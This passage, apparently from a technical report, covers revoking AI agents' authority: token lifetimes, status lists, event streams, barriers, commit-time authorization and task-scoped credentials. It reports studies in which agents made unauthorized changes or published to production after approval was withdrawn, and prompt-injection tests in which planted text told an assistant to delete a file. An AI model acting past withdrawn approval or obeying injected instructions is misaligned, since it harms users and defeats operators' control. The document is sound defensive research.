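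If all 1,000 tasks start at 09:00, the authorization server receives 1,000 renewals at once every five minutes, so agents should renew at slightly different times. If the accounting company runs four ledger servers with separate caches and divides the calls evenly among them, a 10-second cache produces 333 queries a second instead of 95, because each server has to query for itself. Issuing a token also requires a signature, so it may take more computation than answering a query.

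### Token Status Lists

An authorization server can instead publish the status of all its tokens in one file. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines the format. The IETF has approved the draft, last updated on 21 June 2026, and it is in the queue for final editing before publication as an RFC.

The authorization server gives each token a position in the list and writes the position and the list's address into the token:

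```
"status": {
  "status_list": {
    "idx": 4172,
    "uri": "https://auth.example/statuslists/1"
  }
}
```

1. When the task ends, the authorization server changes the bit at position 4172 from 0 (valid) to 1 (invalid).
2. At its next update, it compresses the list, signs it and publishes it.
3. The accounting service first validates the token as usual. An expired token stays expired whatever its status bit.
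4. If the service has no recent copy of the list, it downloads one and checks the signature, the address and the list's own expiry.
5. It reads the bit at position 4172 and refuses the token if the bit is 1. If any check fails, it should also refuse.

A revocation takes effect only after the authorization server signs a new list and the accounting service downloads it. If the server signs a list every 10 seconds and the service keeps each copy for 10 seconds, a revocation can take almost 20 seconds to arrive, plus the time for publishing and downloading. Each list includes the time it was signed, and the service can avoid most of the delay from keeping old copies by scheduling its next download from that time. Many services would then download at about the same time, so Looker and colleagues recommend this only for critical uses.

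The number of downloads doesn't depend on the number of calls or tokens. One ledger server that downloads the list every 10 seconds makes 0.1 requests a second. Suppose each of the 1,000 tasks lasts 20 minutes and gets one 4-hour token. The list then needs 12,000 positions, 1,000 for running tasks and 11,000 for ended tasks whose tokens haven't expired. At one bit per position, the list takes 1.5 kilobytes before compression. A compressed list for a million tokens takes 13.7 kilobytes if 1% are revoked and 122.1 kilobytes in the worst case, when half are revoked.

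If the authorization server goes offline, the accounting service can keep using its copy of the list until that copy expires. A list that lasts an hour covers most outages, but an attacker who blocks the downloads could use a revoked token for up to an hour. Because the list is signed, another company can host it, which makes an outage less likely. Unlike with introspection, the authorization server can't see which token a service is checking.

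A list with two bits per token can also mark tokens as suspended, which would suit a paused task. At an IETF meeting in January 2025, participants questioned whether the standard needed this status, and one said that many enterprise systems avoid suspension because it is too complex (Tschofenig, 2025, *Minutes interim-2025-oauth-02*). The June 2026 version of the standard keeps the status but warns that any status beyond valid and invalid may reveal private information.

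### Event streams

A resource server can also receive notice of changes as they happen. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets companies exchange security events, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) applies the framework to ongoing access. Microsoft based its continuous access evaluation (CAE) on this profile. CAE became generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026).

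If an administrator revokes a user's access, CAE works like this:

1. Microsoft Entra, the authorization server, sends an event to a subscribed service such as Exchange Online.
2. The client sends a request with a token that hasn't expired.
3. The service finds the event, refuses the request and returns a challenge.
4. The client discards its stored token and asks Entra for a new one.
5. Entra checks the current conditions and asks the user to log in again.

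Microsoft publishes these figures:

| Measure | Time |
|---|---|
| access token without CAE | 1 hour by default |
| access token with CAE | up to 28 hours |
| critical event takes effect | near real time as the goal, up to 15 minutes |
| change of network location takes effect | at once |
| change of access policy or group membership takes effect | up to 1 day, or 2 hours for some policy updates |

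A location change takes effect at once because the service already has a copy of the location rules and can check the address of each request against them. The other changes take effect only after Entra sends them to the service. Daily.Entra.News' *What changed on this day* (2025), which tracks Microsoft's documentation, puts the long token lifetime at 20 to 28 hours.

Graslie argues in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that a long-lived token that an event can end at any moment is safer than a short-lived one that ends only at renewal. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good. If every event arrives, a 15-minute wait is better than the hour Graslie uses for comparison, but a five-minute token would end sooner than either. If an event is lost, the long-lived token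 could keep working for more than a day.

Microsoft limits this risk by giving long-lived tokens only to clients that can handle a token being refused before it expires. It falls back to one-hour tokens in several cases where it can't enforce location rules immediately. Another company could similarly issue long-lived tokens only for services that can find out when a token is revoked.

Microsoft's implementation of CAE would not end the invoice agent's access at 09:20, because the end of a task is not one of its critical events. Those events concern the user's account: deletion or disabling, a new password, newly enabled multi-factor authentication, a high risk rating, or an administrator's revocation of all the user's refresh tokens. An administrator could revoke the tokens when the task ends, but that would also end the user's other sessions. McGuinness's companion document on Mission Lifecycle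 Signals is meant to supply an event for the end of a task through Shared Signals.

The load would be small. If 1,000 tasks run at once for 20 minutes each, 0.83 tasks end every second on average, so each subscribed service receives less than one event a second. But a lack of events could mean either that no task has ended or that the connection has failed. To limit how long an ended grant keeps working after the connection fails, the authorization server could send a regular heartbeat, and the service could refuse tokens or switch to introspection when the heartbeat stops.

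The table compares the methods for the 1,000 tasks. The delays start when the authorization server gets the notice.

| Method | Longest delay | Load | Authorization server unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-minute tokens | 5 min | 3.3 issuances/s | agents stop within 5 minutes |
| introspection on every call | one query | 2,000 queries/s | the service refuses at once |
| introspection, 10-second cache | 10 s | 95 queries/s | the service refuses within 10 seconds |
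| status list, signed and fetched every 10 s | about 20 s | 0.1 downloads/s per server | the service refuses when its copy expires |
| event stream | delivery time, up to 15 min at Microsoft | 0.83 events/s per service | tokens work until exp unless the service reacts to silence |

### Tokens that expire in the middle of a task

Every method that ends access sooner can also interrupt work that should continue. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that OAuth clients have to be ready for a token to become invalid at any time. Parallel workers make this harder. Suppose the invoice agent runs two workers that share one refresh token, and the authorization server replaces the refresh token at every use:

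| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:05:00.0 | the shared access token expires |
| 09:05:00.1 | worker A renews with refresh token 1 and receives refresh token 2 |
| 09:05:00.2 | worker B also tries to renew with refresh token 1 |
| 09:05:00.3 | the server treats the second use as a sign of theft and revokes the grant |

Both workers lose their access with 15 minutes of work left. A single worker can also lose access if the server's reply is lost, because the worker then retries with a refresh token that the server has already replaced. Some servers allow for this by accepting the old token for a few more seconds, but a thief could also use it during that time. Parallel workers do better when one process renews the tokens and hands them to the others, or when each worker has its own token.

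A token can also expire between two steps that belong together. At 09:09:59 the agent reverses a wrong $480 entry, and at 09:10:01 the service rejects the corrected entry because the token has expired. The agent should renew the token before starting if it has less time left than both steps need. It is safer still for the accounting service to accept both entries in one request and post both or neither.

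The agent's software also has to find out why its token failed. Expired and revoked tokens produce the same "invalid token" error, so the software should try to renew once. If renewal succeeds, it can check whether the interrupted entry exists, then continue. If the authorization server rejects the request because the task is over, the software has to stop and report the incomplete pair to a person.

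After a few such failures, developers may issue longer tokens. Suppose a company runs 100 tasks with one-hour tokens and no refresh tokens. Ninety-nine tasks take 20 minutes and one takes 90. Doubling the lifetime to two hours would prevent one interruption, but each of the other 99 tokens would stay valid for an additional hour after its task ends, adding 99 hours of excess access in total. A refresh token that depends on the task's state would prevent the same interruption without adding those hours.

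### Choosing which actions to check live

A company doesn't have to use one method for every request. The accounting service can check exp for most calls and query the authorization server only before actions that would cause serious harm in the meantime:

| Action | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| read an invoice that the agent has already read | exp of a 5-minute token | the agent already has the contents |
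| read other confidential records | introspection with a short cache | nobody can undo a disclosure, but the cache limits the number of records |
| post a ledger entry | live query | a fast agent can use up its budget within seconds |
| pay a supplier, delete records or email an outsider | live query | the action is hard or impossible to undo |

A 10-second cache can be too slow to stop an agent from posting ledger entries after its task ends. Suppose the agent has posted 23 of its 40 entries when the task ends. At two calls a second, it can post the remaining 17 in 8.5 seconds, for up to $8,500. In the worst case, the cache therefore allows as many entries as a five-minute token. Only a live query would reduce that number, which supports McGuinness's advice to check each ledger entry against the current state of the Mission, even though entries can be reversed.

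If one call in 50 needs a live query, the 1,000 tasks produce 40 queries a second, fewer than half as many as they would with a 10-second cache on every call. During an outage of the authorization server, the accounting service would immediately refuse payments and postings, but agents could keep reading invoices until their tokens expired.

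## Work that continues after the token has ended

A live query before each payment prevents the invoice agent from starting a new payment after its task ends, but it doesn't stop one that the accounting service has accepted and not yet made. For example, the agent asks at 09:19 for a $900 supplier payment to go out at 09:30. The service checks the token, accepts the request and stores it as a scheduled job. The user cancels the task at 09:20, and within seconds every service refuses the agent's token. The job still pays the supplier at 09:30, because it runs under the accounting service's own credentials and the service doesn't check the agent's token again.

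### What a revoked token leaves behind

Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can store, pass on or use authority. An agent can create several kinds before its token ends:

| Carrier | Why revoking the token doesn't stop it | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| queued or scheduled job | the service checked the token when it accepted the job | another check when the job runs |
| callback, a request that one service sends to another later | the receiver checks the sending service's credentials | a check of the task's state before the receiver acts |
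| token derived from the agent's token | it has its own expiry and perhaps another issuer | ending it together with its parent |
| prepared operation, such as a reserved payment | the final step may need only the reservation number | a check at the final step |

Derived tokens are easy to overlook. If a bank has exchanged one of the invoice agent's tokens for a token of its own, and the authorization server then revokes the agent's grant, the bank's token still works until its own exp unless somebody notifies the bank.

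The same problem occurs inside agent software. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that effects could still happen after a framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

*When Does Authorization End?* (2026) requires that withdrawn authority can't produce new permissions, and that no permission it already produced can still lead to an effect that the policy rejects. One of its examples concerns Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages. A proof that authority had ended was correct for the steps it covered, but it didn't cover the step that adds a message to the log. To close this gap, the system had to block new use of the revoked authority and wait for earlier work to finish, which it could do without blocking unrelated work.

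### A false conclusion from three true reports

Zhu and Wang show how an operator can wrongly conclude that a task has stopped. In their example, a remote worker serves two separate authorizations, A and B. For the invoice agent, A could cover the invoice task and B the company's payroll.

1. Work under A puts a message in a durable queue and reserves an operation with an outside provider.
2. The operator cancels A, and the task's endpoint acknowledges the cancellation.
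3. The operator revokes the token that started the work and sees that the local process has exited.
4. The worker takes the message from the queue and completes the reserved operation.

Everything the operator observed was true. But none of the observations covered the queue:

| Observation | What it establishes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| cancellation acknowledged | the endpoint accepted or attempted the cancellation | running work and messages already passed on |
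| process exited | that process has stopped | remote jobs, stored credentials and scheduled triggers |
| token revoked | the issuer no longer accepts that token | derived tokens, cached decisions and accepted work |
| one provider reports no open work | that provider's own list is empty | messages on their way to another provider |

Shutting down the worker would stop the queued message, but it would also stop payroll. If the worker keeps running, it could finish the invoice task's payment and attribute it to payroll's authority.

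### Ending the authority at every service

Their remedy ends one authorization at every service while leaving others in place. It has five steps:

1. A central ledger permanently retires the task's authority. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate anything under it. The same record fixes the list of services involved and the list of messages already in transit.
2. Each service puts up a barrier. After that, it refuses any action that relies on the retired authority, including an action from a job it queued earlier.
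3. Each service reports the actions it accepted before its barrier went up. Every such action needs a receipt showing that the acceptance came first.
4. The services account for every message between them. Each message has a unique identifier and must have exactly one outcome: a known recipient accepted it, a barrier rejected it or it expired.
5. A verifier combines the reports. It certifies the ending only if they are complete and consistent. If a job is known to be open, the answer is "not quiescent", and if evidence is missing, the answer is "indeterminate".

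Step 4 is necessary because two services can both correctly report no open work while a message is travelling between them. Counting messages isn't enough either, because the totals still match if one message is lost and another arrives twice.

Suppose the user cancels the invoice task at 09:20:00, the ledger retires its authority immediately, and the payment provider's barrier goes up at 09:20:05:

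| Provider's final decision on a payment | Result |
|---|---|
| 09:19:58 | accepted, and the payment may finish |
| 09:20:03 | also accepted, because the barrier isn't up yet |
| 09:20:06 | refused |
| 09:30:00, for a scheduled payment | refused |

The two accepted payments need receipts. The outcome in the last row depends on when the provider makes its final decision. If it decides at 09:19 and never checks again, the payment counts as accepted before the barrier and goes out at 09:30. The provider can stop a scheduled payment only if it checks authority at the time of payment.

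Work can continue after its token ends if it also has an independent authorization. For example, if the invoice task and payroll each authorized a job separately, the worker may continue the job after the invoice task ends. It must switch the job to payroll's authority in one indivisible step, without changing or widening what the job does. If the job needed both authorizations together, payroll's alone would not be enough.

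### What the 17 tests show

Zhu and Wang built the ledger and tested it on 17 cases whose outcomes they had specified in advance. In seven of the cases, a worker tried to carry out an action after its authority should have ended:

| Controls | Late actions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| cancellation only | 2 | 2 |
| authority retired, no barrier | 1 | 1 |
| authority retired and barrier in place | 2 | 0 |
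| the same, after a restart | 1 | 0 |
| the same, with a process that started before the cancellation | 1 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the worker scheduled the action before any control took effect and presented it after acknowledging the cancellation. Only the barrier stopped the action. The other ten cases covered problems such as missing evidence, messages in transit and repeated requests for a certificate.

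All 17 cases ended as specified, including three in which the late action was supposed to succeed. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered and then given new, matching hashes.

The tests involved no network requests, payment company, OAuth server or MCP server, and the "actions" were harmless entries in a local ledger. The results show that the program follows its own rules in these cases, but not how often late actions occur or whether a real provider could implement such a barrier. Zhu and Wang also prove that their protocol never issues a false certificate, but the proof assumes that the list of services is complete and that every service enforces its barrier correctly.

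### Checking an action at its commit point

A barrier establishes whether a task's authority has ended. But an action can also lack approval while the task is still running, because the user withdrew approval for that action or a fact the approval relied on changed. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes checking whether the action is still approved at the commit point, the last moment when a service can prevent the action's lasting effect.

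A service has to check an approval and act on it in one indivisible operation. If the accounting service checks an approval at 09:19:59 and posts the entry at 09:20:01, the user can withdraw the approval in between. If the service does both in one database transaction, a withdrawal before the transaction makes the posting fail, and a withdrawal after it leaves an entry that was authorized when the service posted it.

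Under this rule, called commit-time authorization, the service needs at least one complete justification for the exact action. A justification has five parts:

| Part | Symbol | Example for a $480 ledger entry |
|---|---|---|
| grant | g | the user approved this entry and has not withdrawn the approval |
| premises | P | the invoice is still the version that the user saw |
| dependencies | O | the comparison with the bank statement has finished |
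| binding | b | the request has the approved invoice, amount and account |
| eligibility | e | nobody has cancelled the helper that is posting the entry |

Let s be the current state of the services, c the exact action, J one justification and C the set of justifications available for the action. The rule is then:

```
Valid(s, c, J) =  Shape(J) and Trusted(J) and Coherent(J)
             and  Live(s, g, c)
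             and  Current(s, P)
             and  Ready(s, O)
             and  Bound(b, c)
             and  Eligible(s, e)

Allowed(s, c, C) = there is a J in C for which Valid(s, c, J)
```

The first line says that J must contain every part the policy requires, each from a trusted issuer and naming J as the justification it belongs to. The remaining lines require a live grant for this action, current premises, finished dependencies, a request that matches the approval and a permitted route for carrying out the action. A policy may leave out the premises, dependencies or eligibility if an action doesn't need them, but it must always require a grant and a binding.

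Naming the justification in every part prevents a service from combining two approvals that are each invalid. Santos-Grueiro's example is a support ticket that is now at version 8:

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| still live? | yes | no, the approver withdrew it |
| ticket version it covers | 7 | 8 |
| valid for a change now? | no | no |

A service that checks each part separately would find a live grant in approval 3 and a current version in approval 4. Both statements are genuine, so the service would permit the change, although no live approval covers version 8. Under Santos-Grueiro's rule it must refuse, because the two parts name different justifications. If approval 4 were still live, it would be enough by itself, and the outdated approval 3 would do no harm. (This kind of mixing appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the reported failures that follow.)

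### Approvals that did not fit the action

To see whether such failures occur in real products, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for problems that vendors have since fixed in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands on its user's computers.

In 12 advisories, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. For example, OpenClaw could reuse the approval of a command in one directory to run it in another, and a Cursor dialog hid some of the arguments of the command it asked the user to approve. In the other five, the approval remained usable after a relevant fact had changed. For instance, OpenClaw would still run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it.

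A shorter token lifetime would not have fixed the 12 mismatches, because the approval didn't match the action from the start. It might have made a change less likely in the other five, but the product would still have had to compare the script with the approved version. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro chose the advisories because they involve this kind of failure, so they can't show how common it is.

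### Agents that don't notice a withdrawn approval

An agent could in principle check for changes itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent then received either no signal, a notice of the change, or access to a tool for checking the status.

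The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized change. The services in these runs did not enforce the rule. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
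| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Agents could not detect some of the changes without a signal. In 14 of the 36 runs, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorized change in eight of those runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in nine. The status tool helped only the agents that used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12.

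Notices worked well for the three stronger models, but they have to arrive before the agent acts. Qwen made 15 unauthorized changes in runs with a notice. In 12 of them, it sent the final write together with the preparation, so the notice could not arrive in time. The tasks were synthetic, and each model ran each condition once per task, so the exact rates may not carry over to other work.

Sometimes the agent has no opportunity to react. LangChain's approval feature shows the agent's request to a person and, once the person approves, carries it out without checking whether anything has changed. In tests where something had changed, LangChain applied all 28 unauthorized writes. In matching runs, Santos-Grueiro added a component that rechecked the approval just before the tool ran, and it refused all 28.

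In another experiment, agents fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and then published the code. They had separate approvals for production and for staging, a test environment. The experiment withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it, without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did 12 runs with a service that didn't check the approval, and they published to production in all 12. The code passed its tests every time, so a benchmark that checked only the code would have counted these runs as successes.

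In another 12 runs with the commit-time check, the agent never published to production after the withdrawal. It published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. The instructions had named staging as the alternative, so the experiment doesn't show that agents find a permitted alternative by themselves. The check also allowed all 12 production releases in runs where nobody had withdrawn the approval. Qwen and Gemma rarely finished these coding tasks, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

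The system that selects a justification took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on the first check than a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The complete sequence, including network requests and database writes, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

These times come from a setup in which one service holds the approval and another makes the change, so no single database transaction covers both. The approval service therefore issues a reservation, a short-lived, single-use grant for the exact action, which the other service uses up as it makes the change. If the user then withdraws the approval, the reservation still works until it expires. With a ten-second reservation, a cancelled payment could still go out up to ten seconds later, plus any difference between the two services' clocks.

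### Remembering who granted what

When a company withdraws permission from one agent, it also has to determine which other agents lose theirs. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, studied what information this requires. Suppose the invoice agent has a helper that may post entries, and the permission could have come about in either of two ways:

```
Case 1:   company -> invoice agent -> helper

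Case 2:   company -> invoice agent -> helper
          company -> helper
```

In both cases the invoice agent and the helper currently have permission, so a list of who has permission now would be the same. But if the company withdraws the invoice agent's permission, the helper must stop in case 1 and may continue in case 2, where the company also authorized it directly. To distinguish the cases, the system needs a record of the individual grants, or at least of every difference between them that could affect a later decision.

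Choi and colleagues calculated how much information that is. Suppose the company authorizes the first of N agents and each agent authorizes the next. The company or any agent may also have directly authorized agents beyond the next one in the chain, so there are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants. None of these changes who has permission now, but each could determine who keeps it after a revocation, so the system needs at least N(N − 1)/2 bits for each permission. That is 45 bits for ten agents and about 62 kilobytes for 1,000, which any database can store, so the difficulty is in keeping the right facts and using them correctly.

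One study tested language models with pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same current permissions, later revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit only if it answered both correctly.

| Information given to the model | Model | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| extract of events, up to 256 tokens | four open-weight models | 0 to 2 of 16 |
| the same extract and a trusted "allow" or "deny" | four open-weight models | 15 to 16 of 16 |
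| extract of events, up to 256 tokens | GPT-5.6 | 0 of 32 |
| complete history | GPT-5.6 | 30 of 32 |

The trusted decision already contains the answer, so the second row shows only that the models could follow it. GPT-5.6's failure with the extract doesn't indicate poor reasoning either, because the two cases in each pair had identical extracts and no single answer could have been right for both.

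In another test, two models had to keep their own record as events arrived, using up to 1,024 tokens. From these records, Qwen3.6 answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 4 answered 61. When given an exact list of the grants instead, Qwen answered 94 correctly and Gemma answered 88. The exact list always fitted within 1,024 tokens, so the models had enough space but kept poor records. Even adequate records didn't guarantee correct answers. In one group of 32 pairs, Gemma's records contained enough information to pass four test questions for 30 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

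Choi and colleagues also compared a system that carried out whatever the model proposed with one that first checked each proposal against a trusted record. Qwen made eight unauthorized attempts in each set of 128 cases. The first system carried out all eight, and the second carried out none. The check blocked the actions but did not improve the model's decisions. The study used synthetic cases and few models, but its result supports keeping the record of grants outside the agent.

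An authorization server can keep this record if it issues every helper's token, as it does with a Mission. If agents narrow tokens offline, the server has no record of those grants. The chain inside each token still shows which parent it came from, so a service can refuse a helper if it detects that the parent's authority has ended.

### What a complete ending costs

A task ends completely only if every service that could still act for it cooperates. If the invoice agent used ten services and nine put up barriers to further work, the tenth could still carry out a queued job. Zhu and Wang show that no outside verifier can tell whether the tenth service has work left if that service gives no usable evidence. A service with no remaining work looks the same from outside as one with a delayed callback, so the verifier can only answer "indeterminate".

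A service could avoid this without revealing its queue by guaranteeing that every job expires within, say, ten minutes of its creation, and enforcing that limit. The verifier could then rule out remaining jobs ten minutes after the authority was retired, plus an allowance for clock differences. A company can also forbid its agents from scheduling work at services that offer neither a barrier nor such a limit.

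None of these methods reverses what has already happened. If the payment provider accepted a payment at 09:20:03, before its barrier went up, the money may still go out, and the agent may still hold data it read from the invoices. Reversing the payment is a new action that needs its own authorization. The invoice agent can't do it because its authority has ended. The company needs a separate grant for clean-up work or a person who can make the correction.

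Strict checks can also stop work that should continue. Santos-Grueiro tested approvals that depended on the state of a whole service, and the system refused all nine harmless cases after an unrelated change. When the approvals depended only on facts relevant to the action, the system allowed all nine, and it refused the unauthorized actions in both tests.

The agent's own work can change even the relevant facts. In one test, all five models sent two changes to the same ticket in a single message. Both changes were approved for version 7, but the first moved the ticket to version 8, so the service refused the second. Similarly, if the invoice agent's approval for 40 entries depended on the version of the whole ledger, it would fail after the first entry.

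The company could avoid this by tying each approval only to its own invoice and bank record. But if an approval leaves out a fact that matters, such as the supplier's bank account, the check will still pass after somebody replaces the account number.

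## What tests of task-limited credentials show

Several studies from 2026 gave agents credentials limited to one task, or worked out what such credentials should permit. Most varied what the credential allowed but not when it expired, so they provide much more evidence about scope than about expiry.

### One harmful request, four credentials

Suppose an assistant has to summarise a file, and text inside the file tells it to delete the file. The file is lost only if the model requests the deletion and the service carries it out. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured these two events separately. A test that ran the model afresh for each credential might get a deletion request in one run and a harmless read in the next, which would make one credential look safer by chance. Hagverdiyev's method, called paired replay, avoids this:

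1. The model receives the user's task and requests the content it needs.
2. The service returns the content with an attacker's instruction in it.
3. The model chooses its next request, and the test software records the exact action, resource and arguments.
4. The software submits this same request under each of four conditions, resetting the service to the same state each time.
5. If the service refuses, the model sees the refusal and makes one more decision.

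| Condition | Token names the task | Limits on action and resource | Additional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| broad bearer token | yes | no | none |
| scoped token | yes | yes | none |
| scoped token with key proof | yes | yes | the caller proves possession of a key (DPoP) |
| external policy engine | yes | yes | a separate program, Open Policy Agent, makes the decision |

The test used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ran each scenario ten times. The table counts requests made after the model had read the attacker's text:

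| Model | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Share of valid decisions | Carried out under the other three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 |

In total, the service carried out 1,649 of 2,054 out-of-scope requests with the broad token. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, for example because the model named a calendar that didn't exist, so their failure can't be attributed to the scoped credentials. The broad token also named the task, but the service didn't restrict its actions to that task.

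Hagverdiyev notes that zero is the expected result when a service correctly enforces a list of permitted actions. Each hand-written scenario included this list, so the service didn't have to work out what the task needed. Claude reviewed all 128 scenarios, and an independent human reviewer checked 40 of them. Key proof and the policy engine added no protection in this test because nobody stole a token and all three conditions enforced the same limits.

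The results may not carry over to stronger models. In a smaller, incomplete test, GPT-5.6 Luna made no out-of-scope requests in 253 valid decisions under attack, and Muse Spark 1.3 made none in 234, so the credentials had nothing to block. The attacks were also simple instructions that a determined attacker could improve.

The limits did not block legitimate requests. The service accepted all 2,463 permitted requests that the models made after reading the attacker's text. After a refusal under the scoped token, Qwen3 continued safely in all 113 cases and Mistral in 83 of 154. But a model that took no further action also counted as continuing safely, and the study did not check whether the final answers were correct.

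A further test used six tasks from AgentDojo with Llama 3.2 3B. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and in none of 24 with the scoped token. The agent completed the user's task in only five runs with the broad token and six with the scoped token. In about a third of the runs the agent never reached the attacker's text, so some of the attacks that failed with the scoped token are not evidence that the scope stopped them.

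Hagverdiyev also ran conformance checks, which test whether the software follows its own rules. The key-proof code passed all eight, including checks for a stolen token used without its key and for a replayed proof. The policy engine decided all 21 of its cases correctly, allowing four and refusing 17. These checks don't measure how often an agent makes a harmful request.

### Computing permissions from the task's text

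A company with thousands of tasks can't write a list of permissions by hand for each one. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested software that computes the list. The software grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the combination.

The classifier scores each of 15 permissions based on the task description. The software grants a permission if its score meets a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions. The data were 600 synthetic tasks at a fictional company. Noyan used 500 of them to train RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, and kept the other 100 for testing. For comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given six examples and did the same job.

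| Result on 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| tasks given at least one permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |
| tasks denied at least one permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| precision (share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over the 15 types) | 0.897 | 0.842 |

For the invoice agent, an unneeded permission might let it email outsiders. A missing one might stop it from posting any entries.

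Noyan also weighted each permission by its risk and measured how much of the total weight the software removed, compared with giving every task all 15 permissions. Role limits alone removed 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. This measure counts every removal as an improvement, even when the task needed the permission, so software that granted nothing would score 100%. The version that scored 84.4% left 23% of tasks without a permission they needed.

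Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to be missing a permission and precision to be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. RoBERTa-large's strictest setting reached a precision of 0.941 but left 27% of tasks missing a permission. Claude Haiku's most permissive setting left 10% of tasks missing a permission, with a precision of only 0.697.

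Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to coarse permissions. A single permission covers reading a database, whether the data are harmless or confidential, and it accounted for a quarter of all unneeded grants. Splitting it by sensitivity could reduce those grants, but would probably help less with missing permissions, which were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15 types.

The rules against risky combinations had no effect while the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three of the six departments.

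The study used only legitimate tasks, and no agent carried them out. A hostile instruction in a task description could make the classifier grant too much access. Noyan proposes removing the agent and its credentials when the task completes or times out, but did not test this.

### Deriving the exact call

Even a correctly chosen permission to make payments may allow any amount to any recipient. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, describe PAuth, in which each service works out from the user's instructions exactly which calls to expect. One of their examples works like this:

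1. The user signs the instruction "If the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." The agent's software sends the text to both banks.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program. The bank never runs this program.
3. Conventional software extracts the call that the bank should expect, with a formula for each argument and any conditions. Chase expects a transfer to the Citi account for a quarter of the Citi balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
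4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record that also shows how it obtained the number.
5. The agent requests a $300 transfer from Chase and attaches the record. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000 and calculates the amount itself.

If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user whether to allow it. A fixed limit in a token couldn't express this rule, because nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance.

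Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They also constructed 634 wrong calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition.

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks that ran without a question to the user | Wrong calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| rewritten to supply missing details | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

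"Blocked" here means the service asked the user for permission, so the result still depends on the user's answer. Yan's study of approval prompts showed that people don't reliably refuse such requests. PAuth's prompts might work better because they are rarer and state the exact call.

The test conditions were favourable because the instructions were mostly clear and self-contained, and every tool the tasks needed was available. GPT-4.1 did the translation in the main runs, and three other models also made no errors on the subsets they received. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task. Each service has to do its own translation and sees the full instructions, including the parts meant for other companies.

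The invoice task would fit this design less well. PAuth treats anything a language model decides during the work as an unknown value, which no actual value can match. If the agent had to use judgement to match an invoice with a payment, the accounting service would have to ask the user about the resulting entry.

### What existing standards leave uncovered

Dantuluri and Sundi checked nine existing standards and token designs against eight requirements for agents that delegate work. The table shows which ones they judged to fully meet each requirement. OpenID Connect adds user login to OAuth, and SPIFFE gives programs identities that other programs can verify.

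| Requirement | Fully met by |
|---|---|
| trace authority back to a person | OAuth Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| only narrow authority at each delegation | macaroons, Biscuit |
| tie a credential to its holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| issue short-lived credentials | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, OAuth Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| replace keys automatically | SPIFFE |
| make revocation reach every service promptly | none |
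| keep a complete, tamper-evident record | none |
| decide on access outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

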